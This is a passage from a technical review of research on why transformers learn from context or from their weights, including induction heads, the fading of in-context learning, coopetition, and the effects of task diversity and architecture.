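When all three strengths are zero, a small change in m or p has no effect on the loss, so training can improve only c. This is the slow phase because c alone helps the network tell the labels in the prompt from the other 24, but not from one another. Changes in m begin to reduce the loss as c grows, and changes in p begin to reduce it as m grows. Each strength then makes the others more useful, and the loss falls steeply.

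If this account is right, removing the slow phase should make the induction head harder to learn. Reddy tested this with sequences that contained every possible label exactly once, so limiting guesses to the labels in the prompt gave no advantage. In a reduced model with only the essential parts of an induction head and the MLP, two of six runs learned to answer from context, and the other four got stuck on a worse solution. The full network also did not reliably learn to answer from context.

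Some evidence from other models supports this account. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve suddenly in small attention-only language models, except in the one with a single layer, which fits a mechanism that needs two layers. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) includes Reddy's task as a special case and again finds that the induction head emerges in a single phase of learning. Reddy cautions that larger models may use different mechanisms.

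### Choosing the strategy with the lower error

The race concerns how fast each strategy is learned. Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, developed a theory based on how accurate each strategy is for a given input. Their model has three parts:

- An in-weights predictor g sees only the query and keeps a separate estimate for every item.
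- An in-context predictor h averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query.
- A gate α, between 0 and 1, mixes the two: output = α × g + (1 − α) × h.

The gate can take a different value for each combination of prompt and query. Ideally, it is 1 when g has the lower expected error on new data and 0 when h does.

The error of g falls as an item appears more often in training. With C possible labels and N examples of the item, the part of g's error that more data can remove shrinks roughly as (C − 1)/2 × log(N)/N. The error of h depends instead on the prompt, and grows with the number of irrelevant labels there because h can't give them a weight of exactly zero. With the settings that Bryan Chan and colleagues use to plot their bounds, the cross-entropy of h is at least 0.03 if one of eight labels is irrelevant, at least 0.19 if five are, and 6.9 if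 all are.

An example with invented frequencies shows how the gate can treat two classes differently. Suppose there are ten possible labels and each class's label never changes. A common class is the query in one of every 10 training sequences, and a rare class in one of every 1,000. For g, we use a standard estimate from the theory that starts with half an imaginary example of every label, so after N real examples it gives the right label a probability of (N + 0.5)/(N + 5). We also assume that h gives the right label a probability of 90% whenever the prompt contains a matching example.

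| Training sequences | Examples of common class | g on common class | Examples of rare class | g on rare class | Gate favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 70% | 0 | 10% | Context for both |
| 1,000 | 100 | 95.7% | 1 | 25% | Weights for common, context for rare |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.6% | 10 | 70% | Weights for common, context for rare |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 99.96% | 100 | 95.7% | Weights for both |

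The weights become more accurate than the context after 40 examples of a class. The common class reaches that point after 400 training sequences and the rare class after 40,000. Between those two points, the network uses both strategies, as it did with a moderate skew in the Omniglot experiments. The gate also depends on the prompt. If the prompt has no matching example, the context-based prediction h is almost certainly wrong, and even a poor guess from the weights is better.

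A network's loss on each training example, measured before it learns from that example, is a fair estimate of its error on new data, which it can't measure directly. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a gate trained on these losses does nearly as well as one that uses the better predictor for each input. The proof covers their simplified model, and they do not claim that a transformer contains a separate gate.

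To test the theory, they trained two-layer transformers on artificial data with five common classes, which supplied 90% of the queries, and five rare ones. Each prompt contained one labelled example, which matched the query's class 90% of the time. For comparison, they trained one network with no matching examples, to measure how hard memorising was, and another with a match in every prompt. They also tested the main network with shifted labels, so the context and the weights gave different answers.

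As the training set grew, the main network stopped following the context, first for common classes and later for rare ones. This happened as the comparison network without matches became accurate. With enough noise in the items to make memorising unreliable, the main network kept using the context even with the largest training set. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning was harder to start but lasted longer. In longer prompts, the network did not learn from context if too few of the examples were relevant. In a version using Omniglot images of 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones, the network again used the context for rare characters at first, but did so less as the training set grew.

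The race and the error comparison make similar predictions about burstiness, class count and variation. They differ when answering from context already works well but answering from the weights could eventually work better. In Reddy's account, little drives further memorising once the loss is almost zero, while the error comparison predicts a switch to the weights given enough data, however small their advantage. If both strategies can be perfect, the error comparison does not determine which one prevails. Bryan Chan and colleagues leave this case open, but the speed of learning may decide it.

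### What has been tested on language

The controlled experiments on class count, variation within classes and skew used images and artificial vectors. Experiments with language have mostly tested burstiness and the effect of memorising.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) divides burstiness into two quantities, frequency and reliability. Frequency is how often the first token of a pair appears again later in the context, and reliability is how often the second token then follows it again. Making the Omniglot sequences burstier raises both. With a context of only 32 tokens, induction heads were very weak or did not form. The paper speculates that induction heads form only when frequency passes a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 and reliability passes a threshold between 0.1 and 0.15.

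*Contrast Matters* (2026) extends the idea to real language tasks, where examples can be more or less similar to the query. It reports that models also need contrast among the examples in a prompt, or they may learn to copy labels indiscriminately. The bursty Omniglot sequences already had this contrast, because a second character appeared as often as the one in the query.

The largest model tested was Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. The model learned all four real pairs and half of the invented ones. The researchers then added a contradicting sentence to the prompt, for example that Kaitlyn lived in the imaginary city of Kjheergg. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model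 sometimes gave the memorised one. Even when the fine-tuned model followed the prompt, it gave the memorised city a higher probability than the original model did. This agrees with the theory's prediction that better memory weakens the use of context. The experiment does not test whether the model compares errors, and eight questions are too few to show how general the effect is.

### Can a different architecture keep both?

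Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, attribute the trade-off to both kinds of learning sharing one vector for the query. They trained transformers on the Omniglot task and compared the query's final vectors in different contexts. In a network that relied on its weights, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each character, and changing the character's label in the prompt hardly moved them. In a network that relied on context, changing the label moved the vectors, but the characters did not form clear clusters. Across several training settings and checkpoints, in-weights learning was better when the vectors clustered more clearly by character, and in-context learning was better when they separated more clearly by prompt label. These correlations do not show that sharing one vector causes the conflict.

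The size of the network's parts also affected how much it relied on context or weights. Transformers with 12 layers were better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning than those with four. Widening the image encoder's output from 64 to 512 numbers almost eliminated in-context learning and greatly improved in-weights learning, even though the researchers reduced the output to 64 numbers again before it reached the transformer. They suggest that a network needs the context less when a single image already carries enough information.

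Their alternative architecture, CoQE (short for context-query encoding), keeps the two kinds of information apart. One encoder processes each image without seeing the context, and a transformer reads only the labelled examples. For classification, the network works as follows:

1. It keeps a learned vector for every class in its weights.
2. For each class in the prompt, the transformer computes a new vector from the examples, which replaces the stored one.
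3. The logit of each class is the inner product of its vector with the query's vector, which measures how well the two match.

The network in this design is built to take a class's vector from the context if the class is in the prompt, and from the weights otherwise.

Separating the two was not enough to keep both abilities, however. During training, the network came to rely on the stored vectors and the transformer stopped making real use of the examples. To prevent this, the researchers added random noise to the logits during training and increased it over time. The amount of noise affected the two abilities differently:

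| Starting noise setting | Accuracy on context test | Accuracy on weights test |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 55.1% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| 7 | 88.2% | 77.7% |
| 9 | 86.0% | 72.6% |

The network without noise had almost no in-context learning, since guessing gives 50% on the context test. With a noise setting of 5, the network kept both abilities, and across the training data that Chen and colleagues tried, CoQE did better on the two tests together than standard transformers. But as in-context learning improved, the score on the weights test fell by about ten percentage points. CoQE therefore reduces the trade-off but does not remove it, and the result depends on the noise as well as the architecture.

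They also compared CoQE with two earlier remedies, a penalty on large weights and a method based on *Dual Process Learning*. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tests whether a model can still use a prompt's structure after random vectors replace the codes for some of its words, which removes what the model has stored about those words. Both remedies did worse than a standard transformer on the Omniglot task.

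Another experiment replaced the images with token codes from Llama language models, using the same 90% bursty sequences and Zipf exponent of 1 that had allowed both strategies with Omniglot. With codes from Llama-3.2-1B, a standard transformer scored 50.0% on the context test and 99.1% on the weights test, while CoQE scored 80.1% and 97.3%. With codes from the larger Llama-3.1-8B, CoQE reached only 65.4% on the context test. An exponent of 1 therefore does not guarantee that a transformer will learn from context. These results do not show how the Llama models themselves behave, because the networks tested were small classifiers trained on artificial sequences.

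The closest test to ordinary language modelling used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 short arithmetic problems whose prompts also contained the sums needed to solve them. They blocked attention from the question to these sums to separate context from query. Later prompts included made-up sums with letters, such as L + Y = E, which the model could solve only from the context. The CoQE version did substantially better on these than ordinary fine-tuning, while the weight penalty and the forgetting method did worse. Chen and colleagues note that the weight penalty may need far more training steps to take effect, and that the forgetting method targets prompts with random vectors, which this task does not use. All four versions answered nearly all the ordinary problems correctly. Chen and colleagues count this as a test of in-weights learning,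 but it is a weak one because the answers were also in the prompt.

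## Why does in-context learning sometimes appear and then fade?

Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped training their Omniglot networks after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the weights test gradually rose and the training loss kept falling. Researchers call this appearance and later loss of a strategy *transience*.

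The main network had 12 layers and learned 1,600 characters. Every training sequence was bursty, so the context always included three labelled drawings of the query's character. The network gradually came to depend less on the context and more on its weights, which is surprising because it could answer every training query from the context. It can't have done this by memorising whole sequences, because about 2 × 10²⁷ were possible and it saw at most 1.6 billion.

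### What changes the rise and the fall

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see what affects the height of the peak and the speed of the decline:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as steep |
| Wider internal vectors | Higher | Gentler |
| More characters | Higher | Gentler |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Steeper |
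| Moderate skew (Zipf exponent 1) | Much later | Gentler |
| Strong skew (Zipf exponent 2) | Never appears | – |

The researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 images each, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with more characters, perhaps because each character came up less often. They also replaced the images with token codes from four Llama language models, grouped into classes of similar tokens. In-context learning did not always appear on these data, but whenever it did, it later faded, and sooner than with images.

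The most effective remedy was weight decay (L2 regularisation). With a suitable penalty, in-context learning did not decline before training ended, and in-weights learning faded instead. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning became transient again and in-weights learning did not emerge.

Transience is in a sense the reverse of grokking, since the network moves from a general strategy to stored answers. The effect of the penalty suggests that answering from the context takes smaller weights, which would make it the more efficient strategy in Varma and colleagues' sense. This evidence is indirect, because Singh and colleagues did not measure the norm of either circuit. They found that penalising only the MLPs or only the image encoder helped in-context learning last, while penalising only the attention layers did not. Other researchers have found that MLPs store much of what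 a network memorises, so the penalty probably preserves in-context learning by limiting memorisation.

The benefit of wider vectors also seems to come from weaker competition. When the researchers trained networks on data that only the context could solve, extra width gave no consistent advantage. On data that only the weights could solve, it helped. A wider network therefore probably keeps in-context learning for longer because the two strategies have more room in the residual stream, and not because it is better at using the context. (When Chen, Wang and colleagues widened only the image encoder, which gave the transformer no extra room, in-context learning weakened instead.)

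None of this explains why the network would switch to its weights when the context is enough. In 2023, Singh and colleagues conjectured that attention is too imprecise to exclude the wrong labels completely, which lowers the probability of the right label even when accuracy is perfect. As an invented example, if the context gives the right label a probability of 99% and the weights could give it 99.9%, switching to the weights lowers the loss from 0.010 to 0.001.

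### A hybrid takes over

Two years later, in their study on strategy coopetition, Singh and colleagues reproduced transience in a two-layer transformer small enough to analyze in detail. It had eight attention heads in each layer and no MLPs, and it learned 12,800 characters from sequences of two labelled images and a query.

They tracked the network with four tests. Suppose that in training the character X always has the label 24 and Y always has the label 25. The query in each test is X:

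| Test | Context | Answer scored as correct | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X labelled 0, Y labelled 1 | 0 | Copying from the context |
| In-weights | Two other characters with their usual labels | 24 | Recall from the weights alone |
| Hybrid | Two other characters, one of them labelled 24 | 24 | Recall, with or without help from the label in the context |
| Label flip | X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | 25 | Copying from the context |

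In every test except the in-weights one, the researchers compared only the network's scores for the two labels in the prompt, so guessing would give 50%. On the label flip, which is a conflict input, 100% means the network always follows the context and 0% means it always follows the pairing from training.

Accuracy on the label flip rose early in training, peaked and then fell to zero. Accuracy on the in-weights test barely changed as the flip score fell, though it would have risen if pure in-weights learning had replaced in-context learning. Even in a run 16 times as long, in-weights accuracy reached only 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for guessing. On the hybrid test, however, accuracy reached 98.7%. The network had stored which label belongs to X, but it could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this strategy *context-constrained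 in-weights learning* (CIWL).

Such a hybrid was sufficient for the training data because the right label was always in the prompt, so the network only had to choose between two labels rather than among all 12,800. The 2023 experiments showed an early sign of the same strategy, as networks labelled a character better when the right label appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong image.

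### Two strategies, one second layer

In-context learning and CIWL use nearly the same circuit, which works in three steps:

1. At each label in the prompt, the first-layer heads add a record to the residual stream.
2. At the query, the second-layer heads compare the query image with these records and attend most to the label whose record fits best.
3. The second-layer heads copy that label to the output.

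In-context learning and CIWL differ only in the first step. For in-context learning, the first-layer heads attend from each label to the token before it, as in any induction circuit, so the record describes the image that came with the label. For CIWL, the first-layer heads attend from each label to itself, so the record probably describes what characters with that label usually look like, though the researchers could not confirm this directly.

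The label flip shows how the same second layer can give two different answers. The prompt contains X labelled 25 and Y labelled 24, followed by the query X. If the records come from the previous tokens, the record at 25 describes an image of X, so the second layer picks 25. If they come from the labels themselves, the record at 24 describes a typical X, so the second layer picks 24.

Several experiments support this description. Singh and colleagues tested the copying by setting how much each second-layer head attended to the right label, with the other heads in that layer switched off. The network's predictions followed the attention almost perfectly. They then cut individual connections in the fully trained network and measured accuracy on the hybrid test. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer to the output lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5%. Accuracy fell to 57.5% when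 they removed the first layer's contribution to the records that the second layer matches against, and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to what the second layer copies.

After the initial phase of training, replacing a checkpoint's second layer with the final one had little effect on the network's behaviour. The reverse experiment combined the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later checkpoints, and the network kept behaving as it had at the earlier checkpoint. Together, these swaps are strong evidence that the move from in-context learning to CIWL happened in the first layer, while the second layer kept doing the same computation.

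It is less clear how eight small heads can hold associations for 12,800 characters. The second-layer heads behaved alike on average, but their attention often differed on single sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it was used alone but often lowered the whole network's accuracy. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that each association is spread over several heads.

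### Why in-context learning forms at all

In-context learning appears first, even though CIWL eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues found that the slow growth of CIWL helps in-context learning form.

The researchers first trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, by reassigning the labels in every sequence. Its loss stayed high for a long time, whereas in-context learning had appeared quickly with the original data, which allowed both strategies. So in-context learning was harder to learn when it was the only strategy that worked. They then repeated the experiment, but copied in the second layer and output matrix from a fully trained CIWL network and held them fixed. The rest of the network quickly learned to use the context.

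That second layer came from a network that had previously learned in context, so it might have kept something useful from that phase. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network on data that only CIWL could solve. They took its second layer and output matrix at different points in training and again used them as fixed parts of a network that had to learn from context. In-context learning formed with parts taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences. It did not form with earlier parts, presumably because they weren't developed enough, or with later ones, probably because they had become too specialised.

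In-context learning may also never appear if CIWL develops too far first. When the researchers moved the CIWL-only network to the original data early in its training, in-context learning appeared and faded as usual, but when they moved it late, in-context learning never appeared. The results with fewer characters fit this pattern. With 1,600 characters instead of 12,800, in-context learning never clearly dominated the output, and when there were also only five drawings of each character, it did not appear at all. CIWL probably forms too quickly on such data.

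The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition *coopetition*, a term from game theory. The strategies cooperate through the second layer, which they share, and compete for the first layer, whose heads cannot attend fully to both the previous token and the label itself at once.

Two other explanations failed. In-context learning was not a necessary step towards CIWL, because CIWL formed at about the usual time even when the researchers stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. Nor did in-context learning depend on starting weights that happened to be close to an induction circuit. The researchers identified the three first-layer heads that in-context learning relied on, then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads disabled. In-context learning still formed, slightly later and in other heads.

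The detailed evidence comes from a very small network, and some of it depends on the set-up. A two-layer network learned from context only with one particular way of encoding positions. When the researchers added MLPs and used five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and later returned, so a network that seems to have settled on a strategy may still change it.

### A toy loss with two strategies

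To check whether these ingredients are enough to produce transience, Singh and colleagues wrote down a loss function that contains little else. It has four adjustable vectors, a, b, c and d, with target values a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*:

E₁ = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E₂ = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × ‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ forms every product of one entry from each vector, and ‖…‖² adds up the squares of the results. Each part of the formula represents something that the researchers had found in the network:

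- E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ the error of CIWL. A product of vectors is right only if all its factors are, just as a circuit works only if all its parts do.
- The vectors b and c appear in both errors. They represent the shared second layer, so progress on either strategy helps the other.
- The vectors a and d represent the two roles of the first layer. The competition term, with strength α, reaches zero only if one of them disappears.
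- The two errors are multiplied, so reducing either one lowers the loss. The offset μ favours CIWL, because perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of μ × E₂, while perfect CIWL leaves none.

In the simulation, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160, which made CIWL slower to learn. Both μ and α were 0.1.

A version with single numbers in place of vectors shows why the loss can fall while in-context learning disappears. Suppose that every target is 1 and that the shared parts b and c have already reached it. The loss is then ((1 − a)² + μ) × (1 − d)² + α × a² × d². With α = 0.1, it takes these values:

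| In-context part a | CIWL part d | Loss with μ = 0.1 | Loss with μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With μ = 0.1, learning a removes most of the loss. d, which grows more slowly, can then reduce the loss further, and as it grows, the competition term pushes a back to zero. The loss falls with each row. With μ = 0, the loss is already zero in the second row. Any move towards CIWL would raise it, so the strategy that forms first stays.

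In the full simulation, in-context learning also formed first and then gave way to CIWL, except from a few random starting points where nothing was learned in the time simulated. With μ = 0, in-context learning remained. The researchers chose the terms to produce this pattern, so the match is weak evidence on its own. But CIWL also got slightly worse for a short time just as in-context learning was nearly complete, an effect they had not deliberately built in. They went back to the transformer's loss curves and found a similar setback, which they do not fully understand.

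### Making in-context learning last

The toy loss suggests that in-context learning, which already forms faster than CIWL, should persist on data where it also ends up at least as accurate. On the original data, it is at a disadvantage because it must match the query to another drawing of the same character, which varies from sequence to sequence, while CIWL matches the query to a fixed label.

Singh and colleagues removed the handicap by putting an exact copy of the query image in the context. Each character still had 20 drawings, so CIWL was as hard as before. In-context learning now persisted, and accuracy on the label flip rose towards 100% and stayed there. With the same change, the 12-layer network with MLPs from 2023 also showed no sign of a decline. That result is less conclusive, because in-context learning fades much more slowly in the larger network and had not disappeared within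 the same time even without the change.

Variation between drawings explains this network's preference better than the conjecture about imprecise attention does. The variation affects only in-context learning, while imprecise attention affects both strategies, because CIWL also copies its answer through attention.

Two 2025 studies cited in *Contrast Matters* report that repetition in the context also speeds up the emergence of in-context learning. A repeated word in text usually returns as the same token, so text may resemble the matched data more than the original data in this respect. But nobody has shown that this resemblance is why language models keep their ability to learn from prompts.

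### Transience with one attention layer

Transience also occurs in networks that cannot share a second layer. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a transformer with a single attention head, followed by an MLP, to classify points on a sphere. Each prompt contained 30 labelled points and a query point. Each point belonged to one of five classes, depending on which of five hidden centres was nearest. During training, the centres came from a limited number of fixed sets, so the network could memorise them. They tested in-context learning with new, random centres.

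With two sets of centres, the network went straight to memorising. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, in-context learning appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was more persistent. In the run with 16 sets, accuracy on the familiar centres kept improving while accuracy on new ones fell. When in-context learning peaked, the weights resembled an algorithm in which every point in the prompt votes for its own label and points closer to the query have more influence, but this resemblance was gone by the end of training.

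Each token in this task combined a point with its label, so the network did not need a previous-token head. In-context learning therefore did not depend on help from a shared second layer, but it still faded. Coopetition may explain why in-context learning appears in the two-layer network, but it can't be the general cause of transience. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that transience does not require competing circuits.

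### Do language models lose it?

Large language models can still learn from their prompts after long training. Singh and colleagues suggested that the models might keep this ability because text contains many different words with highly uneven frequencies, which delays the fading, and because developers often train with weight decay. They also warned that small models trained for ever longer could lose in-context learning without their developers noticing, since the training loss would keep improving.

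The best evidence of transience in language models concerns a narrower ability, *structural* in-context learning, which still works when random vectors replace the codes of some words. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues distinguish it from in-context learning with familiar words. They first looked for it in the MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained to fill in missing words, whose checkpoints are public. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell from a word's internal vector whether it was a noun or an adjective. They then tested the classifier on sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy", so that only a word's position revealed its type. Accuracy rose early in the language models' training and then fell to chance.

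The models also changed how they treated familiar words, though more slowly. In a sentence such as "The happy is dog", "happy" is an adjective in a position that suggests a noun, and "dog" is the reverse. Over training, the models' internal vectors came to reflect the word more than its position. The benefit of context shrank faster for common words than for rare ones, as we would expect if frequent training on a word strengthens what the weights store about it.

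Anand and colleagues found a similar loss in Pythia-1.4B, a language model. They tested checkpoints from its training on syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and compared the model's scores for Z, the correct answer, and Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was almost perfect. When a random vector replaced X, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance.

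So Pythia could still reason from the prompt, but no longer with a token it had never learned. An experiment with a small network suggests why. During ordinary training, the codes of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from any random vector, and structural in-context learning disappeared just as these clusters emerged. The later layers had probably come to depend on information in the codes that a new token lacks. Tokens a model has rarely seen may cause the same problem, which could be why some language models fail even to repeat them.

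### Forgetting as a remedy

Weight decay did not preserve structural in-context learning, so Anand and colleagues tried a more direct way to stop a network from relying on stored word codes. They trained a small six-layer model on an artificial part-of-speech task and reset all its word codes to random values every 1,000 steps, a method called *active forgetting*. The model learned to handle unseen words almost perfectly, but it could no longer keep information in its word codes, and it would need that information whenever the context was not enough.

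*Temporary forgetting* keeps both strategies. It resets the codes periodically during the first part of training, then lets them develop normally. By the time the resets stop, the later layers contain a circuit that works without stored information, and the codes of common words can still gain such information afterwards. When word frequency was strongly skewed (exponent 1.5), ordinary training left the model with accuracy near zero on the rarest words. After temporary forgetting, the model was nearly perfect on those words and used its weights for common ones. Continuing the resets for longer made the model rely more on context, so the researchers could adjust the balance between the two strategies.

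Anand and colleagues also adapted the method to a pretrained model, GPT-2 large. They trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens at each step with random vectors and leaving the model's original codes unchanged. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with familiar tokens fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. The same amount of ordinary training did not produce a similar improvement. The effect is large, but it was measured on one simple task, and a similar method did not help on Omniglot images. They have not tested their method when pretraining a large model.

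### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

In language models, one form of in-context learning may also give way to another. Given the prompt "hot cold, tall short, big", a model can continue with "small", which an induction head could not copy because the word isn't in the prompt. Some attention heads, called function-vector heads, produce a vector that represents the task, here giving the opposite of a word. When researchers add this *function vector* to the model's computation on a prompt without examples, the model performs the task.

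Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these with induction heads in 12 language models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- The induction score measures prefix matching on repeated random tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' definition of induction heads.
- The function-vector score uses prompts whose example answers have been shuffled. It measures how much the probability of the right answer rises when the head's output is replaced with its average output on correct prompts for the same task.

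The induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. However, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads, so ablating "induction heads" may also remove some function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads in place. At least in models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on prompts with examples no more than ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy substantially. The difference between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

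These findings seem to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who attributed most in-context learning to induction heads, because the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank as models got larger. A model can therefore depend on one mechanism to continue a long text and on another to follow examples.

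Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores were high early in training and fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism.

This resembles what happened in the two-layer network, where heads that had served in-context learning became part of CIWL. It shows that individual heads can change function during the training of real language models. In-context learning itself did not disappear, because the models could still follow examples at the end of training and other heads were still performing induction. The order of events doesn't prove that a head has to pass through an induction phase. Singh and colleagues could test that kind of claim in their two-layer network by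 blocking the earlier strategy throughout training, and the later one still formed.

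## How does the number of training tasks decide between memorising and generalising?

In the Omniglot experiments, in-context learning was stronger and lasted longer when the training data contained more characters. Researchers have since studied this effect on problems for which they can calculate two ideal answers. One is best for a network that will only meet its training tasks, and the other is best for a network that must handle any task of the same kind. *Task diversity*, the number of distinct tasks in the training data, strongly affects which of the two a trained network resembles.

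In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on one such problem, in-context linear regression, using a limited set of tasks. The transformers memorised the training tasks when there were few of them and could solve new tasks when there were many.

### Two ideal predictors

A task in this problem is a list of d slopes, β. The prompt contains L examples, each with a random point xᵢ (a list of d numbers) and a value yᵢ. To get yᵢ, the experimenter multiplies each slope by the matching coordinate, sums the results to get β·xᵢ, and adds random noise. The network must predict the value at a new point x. Before training, the experimenter draws T tasks from a normal distribution, and every training prompt uses one of them with new random points.

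In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon write out both ideals. The memorising predictor has the T training tasks stored and takes a weighted average of their predictions:

prediction = Σₜ wₜ (βₜ·x) / Σₜ wₜ

wₜ = exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − βₜ·xᵢ)² / (2ε²))

Here ε² is the variance of the noise. A training task gets a large weight if it fits the examples in the prompt. The generalising predictor ignores the training tasks and fits the slopes to the prompt alone by ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks its estimates slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

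prediction = xᵀ(XXᵀ + ε²I)⁻¹Xy

The columns of X are the points in the prompt, y lists their values, and I is the identity matrix. With one slope, the estimate is Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + ε²).

Both predictors read the prompt. The memorising predictor needs stored information as well, much like the hybrid strategy in the label experiments.

An invented example shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose there are only two training tasks, with slopes −1 and +1, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, every input is 1 or −1, the examples lie exactly on the new task's line, and both predictors assume a noise variance of 1.

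| Examples in prompt | Weight on slope −1 | Weight on slope +1 | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.0003% | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.38 |

With one example, the memorising estimate is close to 0.4 only by coincidence, because it is still an average of the two stored slopes. More examples make it worse, because +1 fits them better than −1 and no slope in between is stored. On a prompt from the training task with slope +1, the memorising estimate is the more accurate one. After four examples, it is 0.999 and the generalising estimate is 0.8.

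Training uses only prompts from the stored tasks, so the memorising predictor always has the lowest possible training loss. We therefore need to explain why any network trained this way generalises at all.

### Four strategies on Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used sequences that are a little more like text. A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the probabilities for its next state depend only on the current one. Their chains had ten states, so a table of 10 × 10 transition probabilities describes each chain completely. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains and found four strategies:

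| Strategy | What it measures in the prompt | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency rule | How often each state occurs | Uses the same frequencies |
| Transition rule | How often each state follows the current one | Uses the same shares |
| Frequency lookup | How often each state occurs | Finds the stored chains that fit these frequencies and uses their tables |
| Transition lookup | Which states follow which | Finds the stored chains that fit these transitions and uses their tables |

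The two rules generalise and the two lookups memorise. The transition rule estimates the probability that state j follows state i as (1 + number of times j has followed i) / (10 + number of times i has occurred). If state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 has followed it 8 times, the estimate is 9/30, or 30%. To check whether a network relies on transitions, Park and colleagues shuffled the prompt, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order.

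In networks trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains rose to 64, then dropped abruptly. With more than 64 training chains, networks did almost as well on new chains as on the training chains. Generalising was temporary here too. With 128 chains, the error on both kinds of chain dropped after about 600 steps, as an induction head formed, but the error on new chains later rose again.

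Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, repeated the experiment and mapped the strategies against the number of chains and the length of training. Their networks all began with the frequency rule, and what followed depended on the number of chains:

| Training chains | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Frequency rule, frequency lookup, transition lookup |
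| About 94 to 7,000 | Frequency rule, transition rule, transition lookup |
| More than about 7,000 | Frequency rule, transition rule |

The transition rule appeared suddenly, while the move from one lookup to the other was gradual. The upper limit of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because networks near it would take too long to switch.

### A race between subcircuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, wrote equations for the idea of a race between memorising and using the context. Their transformer had one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. The training data contained K random items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each item with its label counts as a task, so K is the task diversity. Every prompt showed 100 labelled items and then a copy of one of them without its label. The network memorised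 the labels when K was well below 10,000 and learned to copy them from the context when K was well above it.

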